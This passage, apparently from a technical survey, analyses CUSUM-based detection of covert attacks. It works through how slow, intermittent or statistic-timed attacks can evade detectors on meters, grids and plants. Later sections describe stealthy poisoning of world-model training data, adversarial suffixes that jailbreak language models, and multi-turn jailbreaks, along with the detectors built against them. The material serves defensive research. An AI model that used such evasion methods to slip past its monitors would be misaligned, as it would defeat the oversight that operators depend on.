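They remedy this by changing how strongly the detector's estimate reacts to each innovation. For each setting, they find the hardest-to-detect bias that does a given amount of damage, then look for the setting that makes this worst case easiest to detect. The Kalman filter is best at the first step of the attack, because the bias reaches the innovation in full under every setting and the Kalman filter has the least noise to hide it. At later steps, it helps to use an estimate that absorbs less of the bias. Detectors designed for the second step or for the long run kept the distance above the alarm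 level even under the biases hardest for them to detect.

The next test used a bias that grew slowly, closing 1% of the remaining gap to its final value at each step. At the same false alarm rate, the average detection delay was 43.7 steps for the Kalman filter, 29.2 for the design based on the second step and 25.0 for the long-run design. The long-run design had the shortest delay even though the final bias was the one hardest for it to detect.

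The improvement makes the detector more sensitive to errors in the model. When the true process differed from the model by 10%, the long-run design's false alarm rate rose only from 0.5% to 0.67% per step. With a 20% difference, it reached 8%, compared with 4% for the Kalman filter. An operator would need a fairly accurate model to benefit from the design.

All these detectors test each step separately, so they don't accumulate evidence of a constant bias over time. Suppose a bias leaves 0.25 nats of evidence per step in the Kalman filter's innovations. The distance then exceeds 16.75 on about 0.9% of steps, only slightly more than the 0.5% expected without an attack, so an alarm takes about 110 steps on average. A CUSUM test designed for this bias, with the same mean time to false alarm of 200 steps, takes about 12. The victim seldom knows the bias in advance, but a GLR test can estimate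 it from recent innovations, though this adds some delay.

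## Slow and intermittent attacks against a known CUSUM threshold

Suppose a fuel meter's readings fluctuate around a target with Brownian noise of unit variance, and a thief diverts a steady amount μ per unit of time. The information rate I is μ²/2, so the estimated detection delay, ln M / I, is 2 ln M / μ². The fuel lost before the alarm is μ times that, or 2 ln M / μ. Halving the theft rate doubles the total loss, so by this estimate the thief could steal any amount of fuel by stealing slowly enough.

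For M = 10,000 and μ = 0.001, the estimated delay is 18 million units of time. This can't be right, because the delay cannot exceed M.

The law applies to a fixed attack as M grows, and the weaker the attack, the larger M must be for the estimate to be accurate. An attacker who knows M can therefore choose an attack so weak that the estimate is inaccurate at that M.

### The most damaging drift

With I = μ²/2, the exact formulas that Ramtin and colleagues use for Brownian noise become

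M = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1) and delay = (2/μ²)(e^−h + h − 1),

where the victim knows μ, builds the CUSUM test for it, and picks the threshold h that gives the required M. They define damage as the drift times the delay, which for the thief is the amount of fuel stolen. The table uses M = 10,000.

| Drift μ | Threshold h | Delay estimated by ln M / I | Actual delay | Total damage, μ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
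| 1 | 8.52 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.01 | 1,842 | 605 | 60.5 |
| 0.03 | 2.02 | 20,500 | 2,556 | 76.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 184,000 | 5,636 | 56.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 18.4 million | 9,365 | 9.4 |

Slowing the attack helps the attacker at first, but the benefit disappears as the detection delay approaches M. Reducing the drift from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the theft rate by a factor of ten, but the attack takes only 66% longer to detect.

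The threshold changes because a weak drift makes the CUSUM statistic move slowly, so it would seldom reach a high threshold by chance. The victim can therefore lower h without exceeding the permitted rate of false alarms. At μ = 0.001, the alarm sounds as soon as the record is about 10% more probable under attack than in normal operation. This is such weak evidence that the victim would do almost as well by inspecting the meter at random times.

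To find the worst case for any M, we can solve the first formula for μ and substitute it into the damage:

damage = √(2M) × (e^−h + h − 1) / √(e^h − h − 1).

The fraction depends only on h and is largest, about 0.543, at h ≈ 2.15. The most damaging drift is therefore about 3.3/√M. At that drift, the alarm comes after about 23% of M, and the total damage is about 0.77√M.

If the victim raises M from 10,000 to a million to reduce false alarms, the damage from a fixed drift of 1 grows only from 15 to 24, but the damage from an attacker who adapts to M grows from 77 to 768. To halve the worst-case damage, the victim has to accept four times as many false alarms.

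These figures are still optimistic for the defender, because they assume the test uses the true drift. Suppose the defender instead builds the test for a drift of 1 and keeps M at 10,000. An attacker who chooses a drift of 0.08 then does about 289 units of damage before the alarm, nearly four times the previous maximum. With M at a million, the maximum is about 16,700, compared with 768 when the test uses the true drift, so the worst-case damage now grows almost in proportion to M.

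### When an attacker counts as covert

Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert if the delay grows in proportion to M. Whether this happens depends on Mμ², which is twice the evidence, in nats, that the attack would supply in a period of length M:

- If Mμ² grows without limit, the delay is about (2/μ²) ln(Mμ²), and the attacker is not covert.
- If Mμ² approaches a positive number, the delay approaches a fixed fraction of M.
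- If Mμ² approaches zero, the delay approaches M itself.

The formula for the first case corrects the older estimate by replacing M with Mμ² inside the logarithm, but it converges slowly. For μ = 0.1 and M = 10,000, it gives 921, which is half the older estimate but still well above the actual value of 605.

The damage is greatest, of order √M, when the drift μ is of order 1/√M. A drift that shrinks like M^(−1/4) does damage of order M^(1/4) ln M, and one that shrinks like M^(−3/4) does damage of order M^(1/4). Both grow more slowly than √M.

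An attacker who is covert in this sense may still be caught long before the next false alarm would be expected. The most damaging attack meets the definition of covert, yet its detection delay is less than a quarter of M. An attacker who wants an alarm to be no more likely than usual has to do much less damage.

The attacker also has to know M, and *LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker might learn it. If the victim visibly responds to each alarm, for instance by jamming a radio channel, the attacker can record the times of these responses before doing anything suspicious and estimate M from the gaps between them. The victim could make this harder by hiding its responses to false alarms.

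### The square root law of covert communication

The idea of covertness comes from communication theory. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) consider a sender who transmits over a noisy channel while a warden tries to detect the transmission. They measure detection by the sum of the warden's false-alarm and miss probabilities, which is 1 if the warden guesses. In n uses of the channel, the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping this sum as close to 1 as desired, provided the sender and receiver share a secret and the sender knows a lower limit on the warden's noise. A sender who tries to exceed this order either gets caught or sends a message that the receiver cannot decode reliably. The square root arises because a signal of power P in noise of power σ² gives the warden only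 about P²/(4σ⁴) nats of evidence per use. To keep the total evidence over n uses fixed, the sender must reduce P in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of bits, which is roughly proportional to nP, grows in proportion to √n.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, prove the same law for channels with a finite set of symbols and calculate the exact constants. They exclude channels on which silence looks like a mixture of other symbols, because a sender could then imitate silence. Santi and colleagues found that an attacker can hide in a similar way, by mixing actions so that the transition probabilities stay the same. *Fundamental Scaling Laws of Covert Communication in the Presence of Block Fading* (2024) finds that the law still holds when the channel's strength varies from block to block, although a simple power detector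 is then no longer the best one.

In these results the warden judges a complete block of data. Huang and colleagues instead let the warden run a sequential test without knowing when the transmission will start. The sender chooses a power and a duration so as to finish before the alarm with high probability. For a Shewhart test, the probability of finishing unnoticed is

(1 − M^(−1/(1+q)))^L,

where q is the signal's power relative to the noise and L is the number of symbols.

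Suppose M = 10,000, the required probability is 90%, and the noise at the receiver is the same. The sender can transmit 10 symbols at a power equal to the noise, 456 at a tenth of it, or about 960 at a hundredth. These can carry at most about 7, 43 and 10 nats respectively. A moderately weak signal is best here too, although the sender plans to stop before an alarm, while Ramtin and colleagues' attacker continues until one sounds.

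### Measurements that arrive one at a time

When measurements are taken at discrete times, the CUSUM statistic overshoots the threshold, so the formulas for Brownian noise are only approximations. In their discrete-time paper, Ramtin and colleagues prove that the relative error goes to zero as M grows, provided the attack weakens in a way that shrinks the average overshoot to zero. The formula for M then contains KL(normal, attacked), and the formula for the delay contains KL(attacked, normal).

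Because the overshoot condition is hard to check directly, much of the paper verifies it for particular kinds of data. For Gaussian measurements with unit variance, the attacker may shift the mean by μ, raise the variance by v, or do both. The information rate is about μ²/2 + v²/4, and the attacker is covert if μ and v are both of order 1/√M or smaller. The total shift and the total added variance before the alarm can each reach order √M.

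The random attack on Bai and colleagues' linear systems adds variance. For M = 10,000, the most damaging increase is 4.7%, and it lasts about 2,330 steps before the alarm.

For exponential data, such as the waiting times between requests to a server, the attacker is covert if the relative change in the rate is of order 1/√M or smaller. For M = 10,000, the most damaging change is again about 3.3%, because the standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean.

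A simpler condition applies when the data can take only a finite number of values, as the machine's results do. For the machine, the attacker does best by substituting the action on about 2.5% of steps, which prevents about 23 good results before the alarm when M is 10,000, compared with about 6 when substituting it on every step.

### When slowness gains nothing

So far, we have assumed that damage is proportional to the drift. This is right for stolen fuel, but many losses grow faster. If damage is measured by the squared error in a tank's level, a 2 cm deviation does four times as much damage as a 1 cm deviation. Multiplying the delays in the drift table by μ² instead of μ gives total damage of 15.0, 6.1, 2.3, 0.56 and 0.009. The weakest attack now does the least damage, so the attacker does best with the largest possible drift.

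Ramtin and colleagues state a more general result for damage per step that grows as the KL divergence raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1. Total damage is greatest, at order M^(1−ρ), when the divergence is of order 1/M. The divergence grows as μ², so stolen fuel corresponds to ρ = ½ and squared error to ρ = 1, which the theorem excludes. The advantage of a slow attack disappears as ρ approaches 1. With damage proportional to μ^1.5 (ρ = ¾) and M = 10,000, the best drift is about 0.15 and the total damage is 19.5, compared with 15.0 for a drift of 1.

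When damage is measured by squared error, the attacker can do more by attacking rarely than by attacking weakly. If the attacker adds 1 to Gaussian readings of unit variance on a secret, random fraction f of steps, the average squared error per step is f. The victim cannot tell which steps were attacked, so for small f the information rate is only about 0.86f², and damage per step again grows with the square root of the information rate. For M = 10,000, the best fraction is between 2% and 3%, and the total squared error is about 59, even if the victim builds its CUSUM test for exactly this mixture. A constant shift of 1 causes a total of about 15.

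Whether a slow attack helps the attacker therefore depends on what the attacker can vary and what the owner values. If small deviations never harm the process, a weak, steady attack achieves nothing, but rare, strong ones may still do damage.

### Attacking only when the statistic is at zero

An attacker who can follow the CUSUM statistic can do better than random timing by pausing after each substitution until the statistic returns to zero. This exploits the fact that the test discards further evidence that there is no attack once the statistic reaches zero, which is harmless if an attack never stops after it begins.

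On the machine with h = 6.9, suppose the attacker substitutes the action only when the statistic is at zero. Half of these substitutions give a good result and leave the statistic at zero, and the rest give a bad result and raise it to 1.61. After a bad result, the attacker waits for normal operation to bring the statistic back to zero, which takes about five steps. The statistic reaches the threshold before returning to zero in only about one of every 490 such cases.

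| Attack on the machine | Mean delay | Substitutions before the alarm | Good results lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 13.7 steps | 13.7 | 5.5 |
| Only when the statistic is at zero | about 3,400 steps | about 990 | about 395 |

The attacker does about 70 times as much damage in total, though the damage per step falls to 29% of its original level. The attacker needs the results and the victim's scoring rule, but not the threshold.

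The weakness is specific to this test. A second CUSUM test could use only the results of steps that begin with the first statistic at zero. During the attack, half of those results would be bad instead of 10%. With the same threshold, the second test would detect the attack after about 47 steps, by which time the machine would have lost only 5.5 good results. Running both tests would shorten the time between false alarms from 7,350 steps to about 4,400. If the victim let the attacker find out about the second test, the attacker could look for a pattern that avoids both.

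### Scheduled pauses and the smart grid

*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) studies attackers who follow a fixed schedule of bursts and pauses. To keep the average CUSUM statistic below a level h′ that is lower than the threshold, the attackers limit each burst to h′ / KL(attacked, normal) steps and make each pause longer than h′ / KL(normal, attacked) steps. A victim who wants a very long time between false alarms must set a high threshold, which allows longer bursts.

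For the machine, h′ = 3.45 allows bursts of up to six steps and requires pauses of at least ten. Whatever h′ is, the attacker has to keep the fraction of time under attack below 42%. With random substitution, this is also the fraction at which the statistic stops falling on average.

A schedule controls only the average, but the alarm depends on the highest value the statistic reaches. A six-step burst that begins with the statistic at zero has an 11% chance of raising the alarm before it ends, because five bad results are enough. The rule is a rough guide to how an attacker might divide up the time, and following it does not guarantee that the attack stays hidden.

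A power grid is a harder target than the machine. Its operator estimates the voltage phase angles across the network from many meters, and the detector that Kurt and colleagues propose estimates the attack on each meter as it runs. To follow the statistic, an attacker would have to read every meter at every step, which they consider infeasible, so they suggest the attacker would have to plan the bursts by simulation. The attacker also has to leave a margin below the threshold, because the statistic may keep rising after a burst ends while the operator's ordinary estimate of the grid is still wrong.

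The proposed countermeasure to bursts is to run a Shewhart test alongside CUSUM. The Shewhart test evaluates each step separately, so a pause after a burst cannot cancel the evidence from the burst.

Kurt and colleagues also consider steady attacks that are too weak to fit the assumed attack model. If the attacked data are closer in KL divergence to normal operation than to the modeled attack, the CUSUM statistic does not rise on average. To detect these attacks, they propose a test that needs no attack model. It measures the size of the innovations at each of the last 80 steps and sorts the sizes into five ranges that are equally likely in normal operation. It raises an alarm if the counts in the ranges are too uneven.

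The combined detector raises an alarm when any of its three tests does. Each test adds false alarms, so the CUSUM threshold has to be higher, and the combined detector was slightly slower to detect ordinary attacks than CUSUM alone.

They tested the combined detector in simulation on a standard model grid with 14 nodes and 23 meters, and counted an attack as missed if no alarm came within 50 steps. The intermittent attack lasted one step and then paused for three. When frequent false alarms were allowed, the extra tests made almost no difference, because the Shewhart test had a very high threshold. When false alarms had to be rarer, the combined detector missed far fewer attacks than CUSUM alone. It also missed far fewer of the weak, steady attacks, in this case because of the 80-step test. In a separate comparison with steady false readings of at most 0.009, less than half the smallest size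 assumed in CUSUM, the combined detector cut the mean detection delay from 48.0 to 39.5 steps. The mean time to false alarm was about 15,000 steps for both.

This is good evidence that the added tests catch attacks designed only to evade CUSUM. But the simulated attackers did not adjust to the added tests, and a burst weak enough to pass the Shewhart test could still be effective if repeated often. The Shewhart test also needs a lot of evidence from a single step, and the machine supplies only one result per step, compared with 115 readings in the simulated grid.

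## Detecting attacks whose statistics are unknown

A victim can learn the normal probabilities of its data from past records, but the attacker chooses the probabilities under attack and has no reason to reveal them. CUSUM built for the true attack is still a benchmark for tests that lack the attack distribution, because their extra delay relative to CUSUM measures the effect of not knowing that distribution.

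### Fitting the attack to the data

In a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test, the victim estimates the attack from the same data it is testing. For every possible starting point k, it finds the attack that best explains the data since k and calculates the log-likelihood ratio for that attack. The test statistic is the largest result:

Gₙ = max over k and q of [ z_q(x_k) + … + z_q(xₙ) ],

where q stands for whatever the victim doesn't know about the attack, and z_q is the log-likelihood ratio for a given q.

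For the machine, q is the share of bad results under attack, and the best estimate of q is the share observed since k. In the earlier trace, six of the nine attacked results were bad, so the fitted share is 67%, which gives 8.40 nats of evidence. CUSUM, with the share set at 50%, gave 7.89 nats.

Fitting also raises the GLR statistic for chance patterns in normal data. Three bad results in a row fit a share of 100% and give 6.91 nats, so with a threshold of 6.9 the GLR test raises an alarm at every such run. M is therefore at most 1,110 steps, compared with 7,350 for CUSUM at the same threshold. The proof that M is at least e^h also fails, because it requires a likelihood ratio that averages 1 in normal operation, and the best-fitting ratio for a single result averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The victim has to raise the threshold to compensate, which lengthens the delay.

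The next table gives approximate mean delays for normally distributed measurements whose mean rises during an attack. M is 10,000 for every test.

| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM that knows the shift | CUSUM built for a shift of 1 | GLR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 153 | 524 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 73 | 62 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

The GLR test detects an attack more slowly than a CUSUM test designed for the actual shift, but the extra delay is less than two observations for shifts of one standard deviation or more. The extra delay is longer for the weakest shift, though still much shorter than the delay added by designing CUSUM for the wrong attack.

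These figures are for one unknown number. When a model is fitted to plenty of normal data, each further unknown adds about half a nat of spurious evidence on average. In a decision process with 10 states and 3 commands, an arbitrary attack could change 270 transition probabilities independently, and fitting them all would add about 135 nats. If the victim assumes that the attacker can only swap one command for another, there are at most 60 unknowns. Knowing what the attacker can alter therefore makes detection faster, even if the victim does not know which attack to expect.

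Detecting an unknown attack also takes more computation. CUSUM can discard a starting point as soon as the sum from it turns negative. When the attack is unknown, different starting points may be best for different attacks, so the victim has to keep many of them. A direct GLR test on one sample per second would need 86,400 fits every second by the end of the first day. If the only unknown is a single mean, the victim can keep just the starting points that are best for some possible shift, and only about ten remain after 10,000 steps. Similar shortcuts are seldom available for complicated models.

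The victim usually limits the search to starting points within a window of the last w steps. This fixes the amount of computation but limits how much evidence can accumulate. In the table's example, the GLR threshold is about 8.7 nats, and a shift of δ standard deviations adds wδ²/2 nats over the window. With w = 100, only shifts above about 0.42 standard deviations reach the threshold on average. A shift of 0.25 needs a window of about 280 steps. Weaker attacks may still cause an alarm by chance, but this can take a very long time.

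A good compromise is to use starting points that are 1, 2, 4, 8 steps back, and so on. Fourteen of them reach back more than 8,000 steps, and the window from one of them always covers at least half of the data since the attack began. Russo and Proutiere's warehouse experiment used evenly spaced windows instead.

Kurt and colleagues consider attacks on a power grid that change from step to step, so a single fit to the whole attack would be wrong. Their detector instead fits the attack separately at each step and adds the resulting evidence to a running sum (CUSUM), which takes little computation. If the fitted attack could be zero, the evidence would never be negative and the sum would never fall. They therefore assume a minimum attack size, which made their CUSUM test slow to detect steady attacks below that size.

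### Testing for several attacks at once

A mixture test averages the likelihood ratios of all the candidate attacks instead of using only the best-fitting one. The victim gives each candidate j a weight wⱼ in this average, and the weights add up to 1. Each ratio has mean 1 in normal operation, so the mixture does too, and M is still at least e^h.

A simple version runs one CUSUM test per candidate and gives test j the threshold h + ln(1/wⱼ). Suppose each candidate has a bank account, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts test, that receives wⱼ dollars per step, and the deposits across all accounts total one dollar per step. When test j reaches its threshold, its account holds at least e^h dollars. In normal operation the accounts earn no interest on average, so a false alarm takes at least e^h steps on average.

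If the true attack is on the list, the higher threshold delays detection by about ln(1/wⱼ) / Iⱼ steps, where Iⱼ is the attack's information rate. Suppose the machine's owner tests for random substitution on 100%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% of steps, with equal weights. Each threshold rises by 1.6 nats, from 6.9 to 8.5. This adds about three steps to the delay for full substitution and about 37 for substitution on 25% of steps.

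Testing for a short list of attacks can also detect many that are not on it. If the attacker substitutes on 35% of steps, which is not on the list, evidence still accumulates in the test for 25% at 94% of the best possible rate. Attacks weaker than everything on the list may go undetected. With substitution on 2% of steps, for example, all five sums fall on average. The victim therefore has to decide which attacks are too weak to matter, and an estimate of the damage per step helps in deciding.

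Lists become impractical when an attack has many parts. Kurt and colleagues simulated a grid with 23 meters. Allowing just three levels of tampering at each meter would give about 94 billion combinations, so fitting is the only realistic choice for that grid.

### CUSUM on an anomaly score

Many detectors have no model of the attack at all. They use an anomaly score s, such as the size of a prediction error, that tends to be higher when something is wrong:

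Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + sₙ − b).

The drift b combines the target value and the allowance, so it lies slightly above the score's normal mean.

This is still a likelihood-ratio test, though the victim may not know which attack it corresponds to. If b exceeds the normal mean, there is usually a positive number θ for which e^(θ(s − b)) averages exactly 1 in normal operation. Then θ(s − b) is the log-likelihood ratio for an attack that multiplies the probability of each score by e^(θ(s − b)). The usual argument gives M ≥ e^(θh) for independent scores. The delay is optimal only for that attack. On the machine, with a score of 1 for a bad result and 0 for a good one, a drift of 0.2675 gives the CUSUM test for full substitution, and a drift of 0.15 gives the CUSUM test for an attack that produces 21% bad results.

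Setting the drift exactly at the normal mean is a mistake because it makes detection much slower for the same M. The CUSUM test for full substitution has a threshold of 3.14 in these units and an M of 7,350 steps. If the owner keeps that threshold but lowers the drift from 0.2675 to the normal mean of 0.1, M falls to 138. The sum no longer tends to fall in normal operation, so M grows with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. Restoring the original M requires a threshold of about 25, and detecting full substitution then takes about 64 steps instead of 13.7.

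Controlling false alarms also depends on a good model of normal operation. If 12% of the machine's results are actually bad instead of 10%, the original test's M drops from 7,350 to roughly 2,700. Testing the detector on fresh normal data would reveal the problem, provided the data include the plant's less common operating conditions.

An attack can do harm while keeping the mean score below the drift. Suppose the score is the absolute value of a Gaussian innovation, measured in standard deviations, so its mean is 0.80 without an attack. With a drift of 0.9 and an M of 10,000, an attacker who shifts every innovation by a quarter of a standard deviation raises the mean score only to 0.82. An alarm then takes about 3,200 steps, compared with 153 for a CUSUM test designed for that shift. Even a shift of half a standard deviation leaves the mean just below 0.9, and an alarm takes about 370 steps,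 compared with 49 for a CUSUM test designed for it. The score discards the sign of each innovation, which carries most of the evidence of the shift.

An attacker who can write the measurements can report exactly what the filter predicts. Every score is then zero and the sum never rises. A real plant could not produce such perfect data, so a second test for scores that are too low would catch this attack at once.

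### What an attacker can do without causing an alarm

An attacker who knows the detector can aim for the largest scores possible without raising an alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) compares the lasting error such an attacker can cause under CUSUM and under a memoryless chi-squared test. Both tests use the innovations' squared distance from normal.

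With two sensors, the squared distance averages 2 in normal operation. A memoryless test has a threshold of 9.21 if it raises false alarms on 1% of steps, or 4.60 if it raises them on 10%, and the attacker can hold the distance at that threshold forever. Under a CUSUM test with a drift close to 2, the attacker can hold it only at about 2, because any excess accumulates until it triggers an alarm. Error grows with the square root of the squared distance, so the memoryless test allows 1.5 to 2.1 times as much lasting error as the CUSUM test.

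These limits exist only if errors in the process die out on their own. The water tank keeps any change in its level, so an attacker who rewrites the gauge's readings can push the estimate further off every minute. With a 1% false alarm rate, the memoryless test allows a drift of 2.6 cm per minute. CUSUM slows this to about 1 cm per minute.

The threshold also lets the attacker raise the detection statistic once without triggering an alarm. In *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020), the worst-case attacker raises the CUSUM statistic to its threshold and then holds it there. This gives every innovation the same sign, which hardly ever happens by chance, so the paper adds a monitor that checks whether the signs look random. The best attack against both tests pushes innovations as far as the main detector allows, as often as the monitor allows, and keeps the rest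 just on the other side of zero. It does less damage than the best attack against the main detector alone.

A complete absence of alarms can also be suspicious, as it was in the HalfCheetah experiment. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) therefore distinguishes attacks that never cause an alarm from "hidden" attacks, which cause alarms at the normal false alarm rate. Hidden attacks could do more harm against a memoryless test, because it records only that a reading exceeded the limit, so the attacker can make the reading as extreme as they like on the steps that cause an alarm. An operator who looks at the size of each alarm as well as the number of alarms would notice the attack.

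### Evidence from industrial plants

*Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) studied attacks on a simulated chemical reactor. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) added experiments on a real, room-sized plant that purifies water in six stages.

In one stage, a pump doses the water with hydrochloric acid. It switches on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. If the pH drops below 5, the acid damages filters, pipes and sensor probes. Urbina and colleagues modelled the pH as falling by 0.1 per step while the pump is on and rising by 0.1 while it is off, after delays of 35 and 20 steps. They compared each reading with the model's prediction and ran two tests on the errors, one memoryless and one with memory, each with a false alarm probability of 0.01.

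They then placed a device on the plant's network, whose protocol does not check who sent a message. In the first attack, the device reported a falsely high pH so that the pump kept running, and both tests detected it. In the second, the pump stayed on despite commands to switch off and reported that it was off. Only the test with memory detected this attack.

Two demonstrations aren't enough to show how the tests compare in general, and Urbina and colleagues are wary of this kind of evidence. Their test with memory also easily caught several random attacks, so they could have reported a 100% detection rate, but it is easy to invent attacks that a detector will catch. They instead propose assuming an attacker who knows the detector and always evades it, and measuring how much damage that attacker can do.

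The result is a curve for each detector that plots the damage an undetected attacker can do against the mean time between false alarms. In a poster on the same work, Urbina and colleagues define the better detector as the one that allows less damage for the same mean time between false alarms. This comparison is fair because an operator can make almost any detector look good by tolerating more false alarms.

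Urbina and colleagues applied this measure in the testbed, in simulations and on network data from a working control system with more than 100 industrial controllers. At the same level of false alarms, tests with memory limited damage more than memoryless tests, which most earlier papers had used. Models that included the plant's internal state and its commands also did better than models that predicted each measurement only from its own past values.

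The controller mattered as well as the detector. A controller that adds up past errors and corrects for the total can limit undetected attacks on actuators, because it keeps counteracting a lasting error. Attacking an actuator undetected was also harder than falsifying a sensor, which agrees with the theory for linear systems.

These results are stronger evidence than a detection rate because the attacker adapts to the detector. However, the assumed attacker never raises an alarm, so the measure is less informative about an attacker who accepts being caught eventually and tries to do as much damage as possible first.

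### Poisoned data for a world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, so that an agent can plan by simulating its options. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack on the data used to update such a model. The attacker falsifies some of the recorded next states, so the model learns to make slightly wrong predictions and the agent plans badly even after the attack ends.

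In the SWAAP attack, the attacker first searches for a harmful world model that stays close to the true physics, then changes up to 10% of 5,000 recorded transitions so that training on them moves the victim's model towards the harmful one. A weight α sets the trade-off between this goal and stealth. The higher α is, the more closely the size of each change has to match the clean model's ordinary prediction error.

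Hu and colleagues screened the data with a CUSUM test before training. They scored each step by the distance between the recorded next state and a clean reference model's prediction. They then subtracted the median clean score plus an allowance from each score, kept a running sum of the results, and flagged a trajectory if its sum ever passed a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean trajectories. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a random poisoned trajectory gets a higher score than a random clean one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

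| Task | α | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking humanoid | 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 0.665 |
| Walking humanoid | 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 0.520 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.1 | 40% | 6% | 0.864 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.5 | 8% | 6% | 0.550 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.9 | 8% | 6% | 0.509 |

At α = 0.9 the screen performed close to chance, but the attack still did damage. The robot arm's return fell from 1,784 to 1,641. In one set of tests, the humanoid's fell from 866 to 521, with large differences between episodes.

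The humanoid test used ten poisoned and ten clean trajectories, so 10% of either group is a single trajectory. The robot arm test used 50 of each, and the screen flagged four poisoned and three clean trajectories at α = 0.9. These samples are large enough to show that the screen performed badly, but too small to measure precisely how badly.

The attacker in this experiment partly adapted to the detector, because SWAAP uses the clean model's prediction error to limit the size of its changes, and the CUSUM score is a prediction error from the same model. But Hu and colleagues did not optimise the attack against the CUSUM sum or its threshold, and they describe the defences as non-adaptive. A detector designed with SWAAP in mind might do better.

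A training method called TRIM, which discards the transitions with the largest prediction errors as suspicious, reduced the humanoid's return further, from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poisoned data led TRIM to discard clean transitions instead of poisoned ones.

A consistency check could be more useful when the data are complete trajectories, because each recorded next state should reappear as the current state of the following transition. The basic attack changes only the first copy, so the two no longer match. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that changes both copies. With 5% of the transitions poisoned, the humanoid's return was 784, compared with 868 without an attack. The check therefore doesn't prevent the attack, but it forces the attacker to keep the two copies consistent.

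### Adversarial prompts

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities is high when they are spread over many tokens. An adversarial suffix is text that an optimisation program adds to a harmful request to make the model comply.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, treat the start of the suffix as a change point. They standardise the entropies in the user's message using the median and spread of the entropies from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions at the start of the input. They then run a CUSUM test on the standardised values, with no allowance above the baseline.

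They tested it on six open models, using 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods and 1,012 benign prompts. They chose the benign prompts to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks, so a filter based on how surprising the whole text is would do no better than chance. They mainly compared it with a filter that looks for surprising stretches of text. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

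On LLaMA-2-7B, CUSUM had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed filter. Across the six models, CUSUM's F1 scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 and the best filter's from 0.74 to 0.83, and the two were nearly tied on one model. CUSUM also located the suffix well. On LLaMA-2-7B, 80% of the prompts it flagged had alarms only inside a suffix, and the rest were benign.

Accumulating evidence mattered more than choosing entropy as the signal. A CUSUM test reached an even higher F1 score, 0.87, when it tracked how surprising each actual token was. Without accumulation, the two signals scored 0.73 and 0.70.

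CUSUM's advantage disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold without data from one of the five attack methods and then tested on that method, CUSUM averaged 0.47 and the best windowed filter 0.48. Much of the drop from 0.82 comes from having fewer attacks in each test. A detector that catches 84% of attacks and flags 20% of benign prompts scores 0.82 when the two groups are equal in size, but 0.59 with 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts. CUSUM's loss of its lead matters more than the lower score, because a real operator won't have examples of the next attack method.

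An allowance of −0.5 improved the scores on all six models. This goes against the theory, because a negative allowance makes the sum rise even when the entropy stays at its baseline. Longer prompts therefore get higher scores, and a suffix makes a prompt longer. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the prompts on perplexity, so differences in length may explain part of the improvement.

False alarms limit how an operator can use the detector. In a test with more complex benign prompts, it caught 84% of attacks and flagged 18% of benign prompts. If 4.2% of all prompts were attacks, only about one alarm in six would be real. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore also use it to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a slower safety classifier. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, this avoided 42% of the calls to the classifier but reduced the share of attacks caught from 85% to 82%.

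None of the attacks tried to evade the CUSUM test, though several aimed for fluent text and some targeted LLaMA Guard. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an attacker could also search for suffixes that keep the entropy near its baseline. They do not claim that the test is optimal, because the entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and successive tokens depend strongly on each other.

### Risk across the turns of a conversation

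Some attackers spread a harmful request over several messages that look innocent one at a time. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) accumulates evidence across the turns of a conversation. A small network estimates a risk r for each turn from the language model's internal activity. The detector converts r to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), subtracts the average log-odds for benign conversations and adds the result to a CUSUM statistic.

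If the sum is high but below the threshold, a second network simulates eight attacks and eight benign continuations, each three turns long. A large difference between their average outcomes also raises an alarm.

Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream with one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three collections of conversations. On the largest, it caught 89% of attacks and flagged 7.9% of benign conversations. Its alarms came on average 1.11 turns before the model first gave a harmful answer. The best competing method, which retrains the language model itself, averaged 0.38 turns of warning and flagged 5.9% of benign conversations.

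They also removed one component at a time:

| Version | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |

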